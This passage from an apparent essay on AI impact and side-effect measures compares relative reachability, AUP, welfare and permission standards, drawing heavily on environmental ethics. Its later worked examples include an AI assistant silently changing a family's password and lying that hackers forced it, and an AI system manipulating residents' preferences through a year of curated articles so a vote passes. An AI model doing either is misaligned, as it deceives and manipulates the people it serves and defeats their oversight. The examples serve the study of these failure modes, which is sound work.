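One large advantage of permission over the measures based on options is that the robot can protect a keepsake without knowing that its owner loves it. The robot only has to know who owns the keepsake and whether that person has said yes. A paper cup gets the same protection, but the owner can easily tell the robot that it may throw out paper cups.

A permission test is hard to apply because people say nothing about most of the effects of what they ask for. SABench can treat silence as a refusal because its agents have only 18 kinds of action that change anything. A robot that crosses a room flattens the carpet, stirs the dust and warms the air, and it can't ask about all of these. Archard notes that the law assumes we consent to the ordinary bumps and brushes of city life. A robot would need similar assumptions, and someone would have to decide what counts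 as ordinary.

Courts sometimes use harm to decide which effects need an owner's permission. *Property and Projection*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, discusses people who project words and pictures onto buildings without the owners' consent. Two courts gave the owners no remedy, because light is intangible and the projections had done the property no economic harm. A robot's designer faces much the same question. This is Armstrong's problem again, since the robot beside the pool would have to ask about the bucket but not about the ripples.

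Even in an office, people are often unsure what a request covers. Three people who hadn't worked on SABench judged whether 106 possible changes were authorised, without seeing the program's verdicts. For 28 of the changes, there was no majority for either yes or no. For the other 78, the majority agreed with the program on 72. In the remaining six cases, the program had flagged a change that most of the judges thought was authorised.

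The rate of violations also depends on how strict the rules are. Allowing any extra change to an object the agent already had permission to change lowers the share of runs with a violation from 15.2% to 13.3%. Counting only changes that outsiders can see lowers it to 7.6%.

### Whose permission?

SABench's list contains what the user has authorised, but the user may not be entitled to authorise it. If a homeowner tells the robot to put a keypad on the lodger's door and keep the code secret, the robot has the user's permission but not the lodger's. A better test would require permission from everyone with a right to decide, but then somebody has to work out what those rights are. The lease might settle this for the lodger's door, but it is much less clear whether a third person mentioned in an email has any say.

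People can also be seriously harmed by things that don't require their permission. Edwards counts the closure of a local factory as a harm because people lose the chance to work there. They may have had no right to keep it open. An AI system that planned the closure could have permission from everyone entitled to give it and still leave a town much worse off.

At other times the agent should act without permission. Oberdiek (2024), in *The Trouble with Trespass*, argues that someone who enters another person's property out of necessity should not be liable to the owner. If the robot detects a gas leak in the lodger's room while the lodger is away, it should go in even if the lodger has told it to stay out, because the danger matters more than the missing permission.

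Finally, nobody can give permission for effects on some things. The tadpoles in the bucket can't consent, and a wild forest may have no owner. If we take the standard literally, every effect on such things is objectionable, because nobody with the right to permit it has done so. The robot couldn't pick up a pebble from an unclaimed beach. If we apply the standard only where somebody has a right to decide, the robot may take the pebble and also cut down the forest.

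## Is it wrong to destroy something that no one will miss?

A wild forest may have no owner who could give permission to fell it, but people would usually miss it. Some walk in it, and others live downstream and rely on it to slow floods. Most objections to felling it can therefore appeal to somebody's interests. *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?*, a 1973 paper by the Australian philosopher Richard Routley (later Sylvan), describes a case in which no such appeal is possible. The paper, reprinted in Robin Attfield's anthology *The Ethics of the Environment*, is one of the founding works of environmental ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how people should treat the natural world and what value it has.

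In the paper's best-known example, one man has survived the collapse of the world, and nobody will live after him. He sets about killing every animal and plant he can, and we can suppose that he does it painlessly. Routley thinks the man acts wrongly.

Routley uses the example to object to a principle he thinks is at the core of Western ethics, which he calls "basic (human) chauvinism". Under this principle, people should be able to do what they wish as long as they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably.

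1. According to the principle, an act is permissible if it harms no other human being and does the person who performs it no irreparable harm.
2. The last man's killing harms no other human being, because there are none, and he doesn't harm himself.
3. So according to the principle, the killing is permissible.
4. But the killing is wrong.
5. So the principle is false.

The argument is also a problem for any theory on which only human interests matter. Lamb (2018) notes in *The Last Man* that we can imagine the destruction happening after the man's own death, when it would deprive no human of anything useful.

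Lamb also explains that the example gives us a reason to reject a principle, but not a replacement for it. The example doesn't show that trees have rights. It also doesn't show by itself that living things have *intrinsic value* (value for their own sake, not as a means to something else), because there are other explanations of why the killing is wrong.

Routley considered a smaller repair, which would also forbid acts that would harm other people "were they placed in the environment". The last man then does wrong because people would have needed the plants and animals if any people had existed. This resembles the future-task method, which protects a vase for tasks that nobody will ever set. Routley called the repair "none too adequate". One problem is that imaginary people could have a use for almost anything, so it would be wrong for the last man even to burn a chair to keep warm.

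### The last people, the car maker and the blue whale

Routley adds three other cases, each of which closes off a way of defending the principle.

In the first case, there are many last people, and they know radiation has left them unable to have children. They humanely kill every wild animal, empty the seas of fish, and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations. We can't object that this harms later generations, since there will be none. The last people also have respectable motives. Perhaps they believe this is the way to salvation, or they want to keep everyone in work so that people worry less about extinction. A rule against wilfully destroying natural resources therefore wouldn't cover them. Routley thinks the case also counts against two gentler traditions, in which humans are the stewards of nature or bring it to perfection. He argues that both imply we should put all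 land to use, as the last people do.

In the next case, the last man is an industrialist whose automated factories make cars from renewable and recyclable materials. He sells each car to a dummy buyer and recycles it shortly afterwards, so nothing is wasted. Output rises, which pleases him, so by ordinary economic standards he is making the world better off. Routley extends the case to a whole industrial society and says the society "looks rather like ours".

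In the final case, a real one, whalers were hunting the blue whale to extinction for its oil and meat. Routley says this harms nobody in the relevant sense, though it may upset people, who might even be willing to pay the whalers to stop. This case is closer to real decisions than the others, but it is a weaker test because some people would miss the whales. Anyone who counts distress as a harm can condemn the hunt on those people's behalf.

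### Can we trust the reaction?

Routley doesn't argue for step 4. He expects readers to agree with it, and they might do so even if it is false. Somebody suffered in nearly every case of mass destruction we know about, so we have learned to condemn such acts, and we may still condemn one in a story where nobody suffers. It is also hard to imagine the scene without a witness. Readers who picture the ashes are in effect looking at them, and may object only because they dislike what they see.

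The philosopher G. E. Moore had tried to exclude any witness in a 1903 example that Lamb describes as a striking forerunner of Routley's. Moore compared an extremely beautiful world with one that was a heap of filth, assuming that no human being could ever see either. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. But by 1912 he had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it includes both some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

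Two experiments have tested how other people react. Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco, in *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings* (2022), surveyed 1,508 people in Singapore, chosen to match the population in age, sex, race, income and region. In their story, a war has killed all humans but one. The survivor sets a device to destroy all living things in 1,000 months (about 83 years), then dies soon after setting it. Half the participants read that humans had depended on nature before the war, and the other half read that humans no longer did. All rated their agreement that the act was morally wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.37 and 5.39, so whether humans had needed nature made no detectable difference.

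This is good evidence that the reaction is common and doesn't require a human witness inside the story. But participants who agreed more strongly that humans depend on nature in real life also condemned the act more strongly, whichever version they read. They may have been judging the real world instead of the story. Or people who care about nature may be more likely both to say that humans depend on it and to condemn the act. When Lan and colleagues adjusted for the answers about dependence on nature, they still found no difference between the two versions.

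Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, asked 102 people how wrong it would be for a last man to destroy particular things. Each pair of items contrasted something people tend to value for its own sake with something they value mainly for its usefulness, such as an old forest and a new pine plantation, an original Picasso and a print, or a sea turtle and turtle meat. Participants gave destroying the first kind an average rating of 4.64 and destroying the second kind 3.06, on a scale from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (very wrong).

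Both sides can cite these results. People condemned the destruction of things that can't feel, and they judged it differently for different things, even though all of them were equally useless to the people who were gone. But the second list included a roll of new banknotes and a plot of building land, and its average of 3.06 suggests that some people object to destroying things that no longer have a use. The man in this story also leaves for another planet, so he survives and could regret what he did. In a separate study by Bastian and colleagues that didn't involve a last man, the best predictor of how wrong people found an act of destruction was how much they thought it would matter to others.

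Surveys can show at most that philosophers aren't alone in thinking the last man acts wrongly, not that he does. But even if we distrust reactions to such strange cases, it doesn't follow that only human interests matter. Ordinary cases can't show that either, because human interests are present in almost all of them. In *Saving the Last Person from Radical Scepticism*, Pho and Thompson (2023) make a similar point against Toby Svoboda, who argues that we can never have evidence of intrinsic value in nature. They reply that his argument leaves us uncertain at best, and that we can still be justified in attributing intrinsic value to some natural things because we have reason to believe that those things have it if anything does.

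### What if the animals are already dead?

Many of the last man's victims are animals, and even a painless death deprives an animal of the rest of its life. Someone who counts animals as stakeholders can therefore condemn him by appealing to interests alone. Routley saw that a lot depends on whether "others" in the principle means other humans, other persons or other sentient beings (those that can feel).

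Suppose the catastrophe killed all the animals too, and the last man burns down the last forest. Some people will no longer object, or will object much less. In the Singapore survey, the best predictor of condemning the act was the belief that sentient organisms are valuable in themselves. The same belief about non-sentient organisms predicted it nearly as well, but we can't separate the two beliefs' effects because everything dies in the survey's story.

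Those who still object may say that the trees are victims. Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that only things with interests can have moral standing, and philosophers dispute whether a tree has any. It can thrive or sicken, but it doesn't want anything. According to *biocentrism*, or life-centred ethics, a thing can have moral standing without wanting anything. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that anything with a good of its own deserves moral consideration, and that every living thing has one. Attfield supports this by pointing out that our own interests don't always depend on feelings or desires. Healthy lungs are in a smoker's interest even if the smoker feels fine and doesn't care about them. A sceptic can answer that bad lungs will eventually matter to the smoker, whereas nothing ever matters to a tree.

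Biocentrists disagree about how much each living thing counts. In a 1981 essay and later in *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor argued that all living things deserve equal respect, whatever their capacities. Attfield thinks they all have moral standing but not equal importance, because their interests differ. He objects that Taylor's practical rules sensibly allow people to meet their own needs, which the rules couldn't do if every cabbage counted as much as a person.

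If biocentrists are right, Routley's argument still defeats the view that only humans matter. But it no longer shows that an act can be wrong without affecting a stakeholder, because the living things in the burning forest are stakeholders themselves, and the dispute is then about who counts as one.

Another objection to the fire doesn't require trees to have interests. It holds that an act can be wrong without having a victim, because we can have duties that concern a thing without owing them to that thing. Lamb quotes an example from the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who wrote in 1965 that even the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, though it wouldn't be a duty to the painting. Routley likewise denied that trees must have rights for it to be wrong to mutilate them.

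### Species and ecosystems

Suppose the last man digs up the last twenty plants of a rare species and replaces them with twenty common ones. A biocentrist can object that he killed twenty plants, but that objection would apply equally if the plants had been common. If we think the loss of the species makes his act worse, something other than individual lives must matter.

*The ethics of species extinctions* (Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, 2023) describes Holmes Rolston's view that species matter morally. Rolston regards a species as a form of life that continues through history by means of individual organisms. When humans cause an extinction, they end that history and prevent anything more from evolving from it, which Rolston calls a "superkilling". One of his examples is a collector who wipes out a rare butterfly to raise the price of the specimens already in collections. Critics doubt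 that a species has interests or that its value exists independently of anyone valuing it.

J. Baird Callicott starts from the "land ethic" of the forester Aldo Leopold, who in 1949 judged acts by whether they help to keep the "biotic community" whole, stable and beautiful. The biotic community is all the living things in a place. Callicott once argued that the good of this community should override the good of its individual members, though he later qualified the view. Unlike Rolston, he thinks value comes from human feelings, including our sense of belonging to the community. One objection, which Attfield attributes to Domsky, is that we could recognise that an alien creature matters morally even if we shared no community with it.

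The table shows how far each view can object to the last man, if we leave aside what his acts say about him.

| What matters for its own sake | Burns a forest full of animals | Burns a forest with no animals | Replaces the last plants of a species with common ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interests | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Interests of sentient beings | Objects | No objection | No objection |
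| All individual living things | Objects | Objects | Objects only to the killing |
| Species and ecosystems | Objects | Objects | Objects to losing the species |

Only the last row clearly goes beyond stakeholders. A few philosophers, such as Lawrence Johnson, argue that a species has interests of its own, which would make even that row about a stakeholder. If they are wrong, the loss of a species can be bad without harming any being's interests.

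### What sort of person would do that?

Perhaps the problem is the last man's character. Thomas Hill (1983), in *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments*, describes a wealthy man who bought a house with a beautiful garden and a huge old avocado tree. He wanted more sun and less work, so he cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. The man owned the property and may have violated nobody's rights, but Hill still wondered what sort of person would do that.

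Hill compares him with a grandson who pretends to be devoted to his grandmother until he inherits her money, and then secretly spits on her grave. The spitting may harm nobody, but it shows something bad about the grandson. Similarly, Hill argues that people who are indifferent to nature often lack traits that help make us humble, grateful and able to appreciate the good in others. Someone who sees a redwood forest only as timber may be unable to see anything beyond themselves and their own group as important.

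This explains our reaction to the last man without giving trees interests or intrinsic value. But Tom Regan objected that an ideal of not destroying things makes no sense unless those things have some value of their own. We wouldn't think badly of the last man for crushing gravel, so if burning a forest reveals a fault in him, forests must differ from gravel in some relevant way.

We can also change the example so that nobody shows arrogance or ingratitude. Suppose the last man loves the forest and burns it down by accident, or an automated machine fells it because of a navigation error after everyone has died. Anyone who thinks something bad has still happened can't explain it by what the act reveals about a person's character. This matters for side effects because they are often accidents.

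Hill partly answers both objections in his later work, *Finding Value in Nature* (2006). He describes a virtue of appreciating what is good in all sorts of things, which includes valuing parts of nature for their own sake. He writes that if humans disappeared tomorrow, many of us would count it a further misfortune for the Earth to then become a lifeless rock. He thinks this is largely, but perhaps not entirely, out of concern for animals. He still rejects the idea that value is a mysterious extra property of forests. For him, calling a forest valuable in itself means roughly that it deserves to be valued for its own sake and that people who value it this way needn't be mistaken.

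That answers Regan, but it brings Hill's view much closer to Routley's. If the virtue is appreciating what is good, then the last man's fault is that he fails to appreciate something good.

### What people would want on reflection

In *Environmental Ethics and Weak Anthropocentrism* (1984), Bryan Norton defended another form of anthropocentrism, the view that only human beings or human interests matter morally for their own sake. He distinguished *felt preferences*, which are whatever a person happens to want, from *considered preferences*, which the person would have after careful thought and with a reasonable view of the world. Strong anthropocentrism bases all value on felt preferences, while weak anthropocentrism also counts considered preferences and the ideals behind them. Norton thought the weak form was enough for environmental ethics.

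On this view, the last man may feel like burning the forest, but a thoughtful person who understood how forests evolve and how humans fit into nature would hold ideals that condemn burning it. Human ideals are then enough to explain why the act is wrong.

Attfield replies that considered preferences aren't guaranteed to protect enough of nature. Suppose the last man has studied ecology, thought about it for years and still wants to burn the forest. If his own considered preferences decide the matter, Norton can't object. Norton could appeal instead to the ideals of other reflective people, but then we can ask why they hold them. If they think forests are worth keeping whether or not anyone benefits, they already believe what Routley wanted to show. They might instead think such ideals make people's lives better, but then it is unclear why the ideals should still apply when there are no more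 lives to improve.

Norton's position is stronger as practical advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) describes "enlightened" anthropocentrists, who hold that duties to present and future people are enough to justify protecting the environment. They may be right about most real forests, since these nearly always matter to somebody. The last man case tests theories, and a theory that fails it could still lead to good policies.

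### Three senses of "intrinsic value"

Some people reject Routley's conclusion because they think value makes no sense without someone to value things. Routley and Routley reply in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that a definition can't settle this. Ordinary usage doesn't restrict words such as "value" to humans, so a definition that does is a substantive claim and needs an argument.

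Part of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "intrinsic value." In *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value* (1992), John O'Neill separated three senses of the term. The table applies them to the widow's bathwater from Armstrong's example and to a rare orchid.

| Sense | What it means | The bathwater | The orchid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-instrumental | Valuable for its own sake, not only as a means | Yes, to the widow | Yes, if we value it for its own sake |
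| Non-relational | Valuable because of its own properties alone | No, it matters because of who bathed in it | Not if it matters because it is rare |
| Objective | Valuable whether or not anyone values it | Probably not | Disputed |

The last man argument relies only on the first sense. We can care now about what happens to the forest after we are gone, just as people care about what happens to their grandchildren. So someone who believes that all value depends on valuers can still think that the last man destroys something valuable. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin likewise argue that environmentalists don't need to believe in objective moral facts. The experiments also used different senses. Lan and colleagues asked about value "independent of anything else", while Bastian and colleagues asked about value in a thing's own right.

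By 2007, critics including Norton wanted to abandon the concept of intrinsic value, which they found metaphysically doubtful and of little use for policy. Katie McShane defended it that year in *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn't Give Up on Intrinsic Value*, arguing that a claim about intrinsic value is a claim about how we have reason to care about something. We care about a friend in a different way from a good hammer, and describing both as useful would miss something important about friendship. Similarly, two people might vote for the same forest reserve, one out of love for the forest and the other to protect the water supply. The concept of intrinsic value lets us ask whether the first person's attitude is appropriate, without first deciding whether value exists independently of us.

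### Value is not the same as lack of change

If the last man does wrong even though he affects nobody, Turner's claim that impact happens to agents may leave something out. Routley's argument still doesn't support a penalty on how much the world changes, because he condemns the last man for what he destroys rather than for how much he alters.

The philosopher Donald Scherer imagined planets called Lifeless, Flora and Fauna. According to Attfield, Scherer held that it makes sense to value how things go on Flora, which has plants, and on Fauna, which has animals, but not on Lifeless, unless someone modifies it so that it could support life. Blowing up a mountain on Lifeless would have little or no moral importance, even though the physical change would be huge. Pulling up the last twenty orchids of a species on Flora would change far less, but on Rolston's view it would be a serious wrong.

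A penalty for deviating from the starting state would also work badly in a real forest, where trees fall, fires clear the ground, and new species arrive. Attfield notes that many ecologists have given up the idea of a balance of nature, because disturbance is as normal as stability. An agent that tried to keep everything as it was would have to put out every fire and pull up every unfamiliar seedling. This is also a problem for ecosystem-centred ethics, because if an ecosystem has no normal condition, it is hard to say what is good for it.

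An inaction baseline avoids this problem because it includes the changes that would have happened anyway. It also fits Rolston's view that natural extinctions are like natural deaths and only those that humans cause are like killings. But it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Wienhues and colleagues mention the smallpox virus as an exception to the general agreement that it is wrong for humans to cause extinctions. Relative reachability would treat the end of smallpox much like the end of the blue whale, since each makes every state containing that form of life unreachable. A designer could give the states with smallpox less weight, but would first have to decide that they matter less.

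A penalty for losing species could be both stakeholder-independent and value-agnostic, since a program could count the species. But it would still depend on a judgement about what is worth protecting, and people who believe in intrinsic value disagree about that.

Suppose feral goats are eating the last plants of a rare species on an uninhabited island, and a robot can save the plants only by killing the goats. If the penalty counts sentient animals, the robot should leave the goats alone. If it counts every living thing equally, as Taylor might want, the answer depends on how many goats would die and how many plants the robot would save. If it counts species, and goats are common elsewhere, the robot should kill them.

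## Where do the definitions give different verdicts?

Relative reachability, AUP, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' welfare measure, and the permission standard also give different verdicts on more ordinary cases than the goats on the island.

Some verdicts follow from a formula and the description of the case alone. Others also depend on a choice that the description leaves open, such as whether a state includes the past. A designer can change the second kind of verdict by making a different choice, but has to change the formula to avoid the first kind.

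### An eyesore that everyone wants gone

Suppose a robot laying a cycle path knocks down a derelict concrete kiosk that it could have gone around. Nobody can rebuild the kiosk. Everyone in the village, including the owner, is delighted, but nobody had told the robot it could do this.

Relative reachability treats this like breaking a vase. Half of all the states, those in which the kiosk is standing, are now out of reach, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. The village can build a playground on the site, but this doesn't reduce the penalty, because the formula counts only losses and the robot could already have reached the states with a playground by demolishing the kiosk.

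AUP's penalty depends on the auxiliary goals. A goal of sheltering from the rain becomes harder to achieve and a goal of crossing the site becomes easier, and both changes add to the penalty. If none of the goals involves the site, there is no penalty.

A welfare measure agrees with the 2016 remark by Amodei and colleagues. Nobody's prospects have fallen, so a score that counts only losses gives no penalty, and the expected-value score rewards the robot. The result could be different if bats were roosting in the kiosk and the designer had put them on the list. A permission standard penalizes the robot because the owner, though pleased afterwards, hadn't agreed beforehand.

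Relative reachability gives the verdict that is hardest to accept here, since the village might have paid for the demolition. The permission verdict is easier to accept because the robot could have asked. A defender of relative reachability could give less weight to states in which the kiosk is standing, but then somebody has to know that it is an eyesore. They could also accept the mistake, because a robot that wrongly spares a kiosk does little harm when the villagers can still demolish it themselves.

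### A forest put back exactly as it was

Suppose the robot clears a wood to make room for its materials. When the path is finished, it puts back every tree, fern and beetle so exactly that no expert could tell the difference.

Robert Elliot argues in *Faking Nature* (1982) that something would still be missing even if the restoration were perfect. He was responding to real proposals, such as mining the sands of Fraser Island in Australia and then replanting them. Supporters of such schemes assume that creating something of equal value later makes up for the destruction. Elliot calls this assumption the *restoration thesis* and rejects it.

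Elliot's reason is that a thing's origin can be part of its value. Someone who has been promised a Vermeer for their birthday will be disappointed by an exact replica. The owner of a beautiful carving no longer values it in the same way after learning that it is made from the bone of a person killed for that purpose, even though the carving hasn't changed. Elliot thinks we value wild forests partly because they exist independently of us, which isn't true of a forest that somebody has assembled.

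The loss doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. If a thief secretly swaps my Vermeer for a perfect copy, I have lost something valuable without knowing it. But Elliot doesn't claim that everything natural is good, since diseases are natural too, or that the loss always outweighs the benefits of a mine. He also thinks a restored forest is worth far more than a plastic one.

Elliot considers the objection that forgery matters in art because a painting is somebody's work, whereas a forest has no author. He replies that our judgments of nature also depend on what we know. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash, but valued it less after learning that people had planted it to replace a burnt forest. He adds that a trained eye can often tell a planted forest from an original one.

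This is a good reply about real restoration, but it is weaker when the copy is exact, because a trained eye would find no difference. We can also compare two identical forests, one regrown after lightning and the other after a bulldozer. Only the first is natural by Elliot's definition, which is roughly "unmodified by human activity". Someone who thinks the two forests are equally valuable can still say that whoever sent the bulldozer did something wrong.

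The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a different reason for keeping the original wood, which would apply equally to a garden or a college. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He distinguishes valuing a thing from valuing only the value it contains. If I happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, I valued only the first statue's beauty and not the statue itself.

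A valuable enough replacement can outweigh the bias. If the wood is worth 100 and the bias adds 20, replacing the wood is justified only if the replacement is worth more than 120. An exact copy would be worth only 100, so it wouldn't justify replacing the wood.

In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes Cohen's essay, Ralf Bader points out that the copy, once made, is also an existing valuable thing, so it too is worth 120. We should therefore regret the replacement in advance but have nothing to regret afterwards, which is odd.

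Bader also asks what the bias implies for bad things, such as the kiosk. If existing good things get a bonus, existing bad things should perhaps get a penalty. Suppose the kiosk is worth −10 and the bias subtracts another 3, for a total of −13. Replacing it with a worse kiosk worth −12 would then count as an improvement. But once we had built the new kiosk, it would be worth −15, and we would have reason to replace it with one worth −14, and so on.

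Another problem is that Cohen's principle favours whatever exists now. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that we find a counterfeit of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could exchange it for the original. Nebel thinks we should make the exchange, but the principle gives us a reason to keep the counterfeit and none to recover the original. Similarly, once the robot has cleared the wood, the principle gives it no reason to put the wood back.

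Some of Cohen's critics accept the bias but explain it by somebody's interests. Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) bases it on people's attachment to things and the pain of losing them, which would make the villagers the stakeholders. Nebel suggests we should preserve a valuable thing because its survival is good for the thing itself, and finds it plausible that bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem. On that view, the wood is a stakeholder. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that our judgments about Cohen's own examples don't favour his principle over more standard views of value, although a new example does.

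Under relative reachability, an exact copy of the wood is the same state as the original. Without discounting, the robot therefore gets no penalty for clearing the wood if it can restore it, even if it never does. This seems to me the hardest verdict to accept. With discounting, the robot is penalized for clearing the wood, because the original state is now many steps away. But if the baseline is inaction for one step, restoring the wood doesn't offset any of that penalty. AUP also treats the copy and the original as the same, because its auxiliary goals assign rewards to states.

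A designer who agrees with Elliot could have each state record whether anyone has ever cleared the ground. Once the robot cleared a wood, it could never get back to a state with an untouched wood, so the loss would be lasting. But the designer has to pick out this one fact about the past, because if states recorded everything that had ever happened, every action would be irreversible. This is the same problem as with the molecules in Armstrong's bucket.

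The welfare verdict depends on who counts and on what welfare is. If animals count, the copy doesn't make up for the squirrels that died, because the squirrels in the new wood are different animals. A walker who wants to be in an ancient wood has the same experience in the copy but doesn't get what they want, so they are worse off if welfare includes getting what you want, but not if it consists only of experiences. The permission verdict depends on who is entitled to decide about the wood and whether they agreed to the whole plan.

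### A password that nobody was told

Suppose a family asks an AI assistant to tidy up the family's online accounts. While doing this, the assistant changes the password of one account and doesn't tell anyone. The files in that account are all still there, but nobody in the family can open them.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses a changed password as an example of an *epistemic side effect*, a side effect on what somebody knows or believes. Such effects include false beliefs and ignorance, but true beliefs can also be unwelcome, as when someone finds out about their own surprise party.

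Relative reachability gives almost no penalty for changing the password, because the assistant can change it back in one step. AUP gives almost none either, as with the keypad on the lodger's door. A welfare measure can also miss the problem if the value function depends only on the state of the world. The function then describes how well things would go for somebody who knew that state and so would type in the new password.

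Klassen and colleagues therefore use a value function with two inputs. When the robot finishes, its extra reward is

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_V\left[V(h, s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state in which the robot leaves things and $h$ is everything the human has observed. The average is over the value functions that the human might have. What the human will do depends on $h$, and what happens as a result depends on $s'$. Someone who hasn't seen the new password will try the old one and fail, so the value falls.

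They tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks before a human comes in. The human can't see into closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. The robot needs both the dishes and the utensils, which start in different cupboards. The table shows how many points the human loses because of the robot's behaviour, depending on how the designer models the human.

| Situation | Robot ignores the human | Robot assumes the human sees everything | Robot considers what the human has seen |
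|---|---|---|---|
| Human needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | Cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Floor is wet and has a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three situations, the robot that ignores the human puts everything in the cupboard it can use most quickly. The robot that assumes the human sees everything chooses the cupboard that would be most convenient for such a human. Only the robot that considers what the human has seen puts each thing back where the human expects it, which lowers the robot's own score by four points.

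The last two situations show more clearly why beliefs matter. If the robot knocks over the warning sign, the human thinks the floor is dry and slips. The robot that assumes the human sees everything has no reason to avoid the sign, because such a human wouldn't need it. In the final situation, leaving the cupboard open gives the human a true belief, that there is food inside, and the human eats the food and gets sick. The robot that considers what the human has seen closes the door.

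The method has no direct penalty for false beliefs, so it penalizes one only if it leads to a loss for the person who holds it. Suppose the assistant tells the family that hackers forced it to change the password, and this lie never affects anything they do. The assistant then gets no penalty for the lie. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method can't easily represent a person whose aim is to learn something, such as where an object is. They don't think every false belief is bad, since parents tell their children about the tooth fairy.

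The researchers also wrote the possible human policies by hand. In an earlier version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, they suggest that a robot could instead simulate the human, if it knows what the human can observe and can take equivalent actions itself. The robot would then need only a range of goals the human might have.

Under both relative reachability and AUP, locking a family out of its own files has almost no impact, and this is the hardest verdict to accept. Adding people's beliefs to the description of each state wouldn't help much. People can't unlearn things at will, so the measures would penalize the assistant for almost any news it gave anyone. It would be better to measure which states the family can reach, given what they know. But the measure would then be relative to particular stakeholders, so its defenders would lose the advantage of not having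 to say who is affected.

A permission standard gives a sensible verdict here, because nobody had asked for a new password. It would do worse if the family had asked for one and the assistant had forgotten to tell them what it was. The change would then be authorised, but the family would still be locked out.

### A town that has stopped objecting

Suppose an AI system has to get a bypass approved, and the best route runs through a park. The residents can block the plan, and at first nearly all of them would. But the system also chooses what they read online, and for a year it shows them true articles that make parks seem dull and neglected. By the time of the vote, nobody objects.

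Suppose each resident originally valued the park at 10 points and now values it at 0, and the bypass is worth 2 points to each of them. Each resident loses 8 points by their earlier preferences but gains 2 by their later ones. The formula for welfare is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide which preferences to put into it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the choice with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob originally rates each time the system shows him one at −100, but rates each time at +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. If doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob, the totals for three occasions are as follows.

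| Preferences used | Total | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at the start | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Those he has at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Converts him |
| Those he has at the end | 300 | Converts him |

Using the earlier preferences also has a drawback. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, it will try to keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

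Using earlier preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his original preferences would urge him to become a poet and remain one.

Judging outcomes by people's later preferences allows for the possibility that they have learned something. A patient may be glad that therapy has changed what they want, and a student may come to love a subject they once avoided. But a system that uses this standard can succeed by making people easier to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for systems that shape people's wishes to suit the systems' own ends while seeming to serve them.

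The numbers don't show which changes are improvements. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's case also fits stories where the influence seems desirable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should ideally take account of legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, while we might want it to ignore illegitimate ones. This approach requires somebody to decide which changes are legitimate.

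Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing between preferences and find problems with all of them. One uses the preferences people would have had without the system, much like an inaction baseline. This would protect the town from the year of articles, but it would give a tutor no credit for a love of mathematics that the student would never have developed alone. Another allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except doing nothing.

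In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) agree that the unanimous test would often recommend inaction. They think AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and propose limits on how the systems do so. One limit is on how far a person, looking back at the end, would reject what has happened. By itself, this limit would allow what happened in the town, because the residents would look back with the preferences the system gave them. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on how far a system can shift people's beliefs and preferences.

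For relative reachability, the verdict depends on whether the state includes preferences. Even if it does, the undiscounted penalty is zero for changing the residents' minds if the system could change them back. AUP does better. The residents could have stopped the system from doing many things and now they won't, so the system is better able to achieve other goals. AUP counts that gain as impact without any information about what the residents want, as long as they would have blocked some of the auxiliary goals.

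Under a permission standard, the verdict depends on whether the vote counts as permission. Everyone entitled to object has agreed, but only after the system spent a year influencing them. Kanwal and Tran note that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or pathology. A similar rule might disqualify the vote, though true articles about a dull park are far from coercive.

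A welfare measure based on later preferences gives the verdict hardest to accept, because the more thoroughly the system changes people, the better it scores. Its defenders could instead use the preferences people would have had without the system, and make exceptions for influence people ask for in advance, such as lessons or therapy. The measure would then not penalize the tutor if the student who signs up for mathematics comes to love it.

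### People who would not otherwise have lived

The system in the town changed what people want, but a large enough decision can also change which people exist. Suppose an AI system has to keep a country's food cheap for the next century. The cheapest plan drains an aquifer that takes thousands of years to refill, while a more expensive plan leaves it full. Under the cheapest plan, people three centuries from now will have too little water, which will make their lives hard but still worth living.

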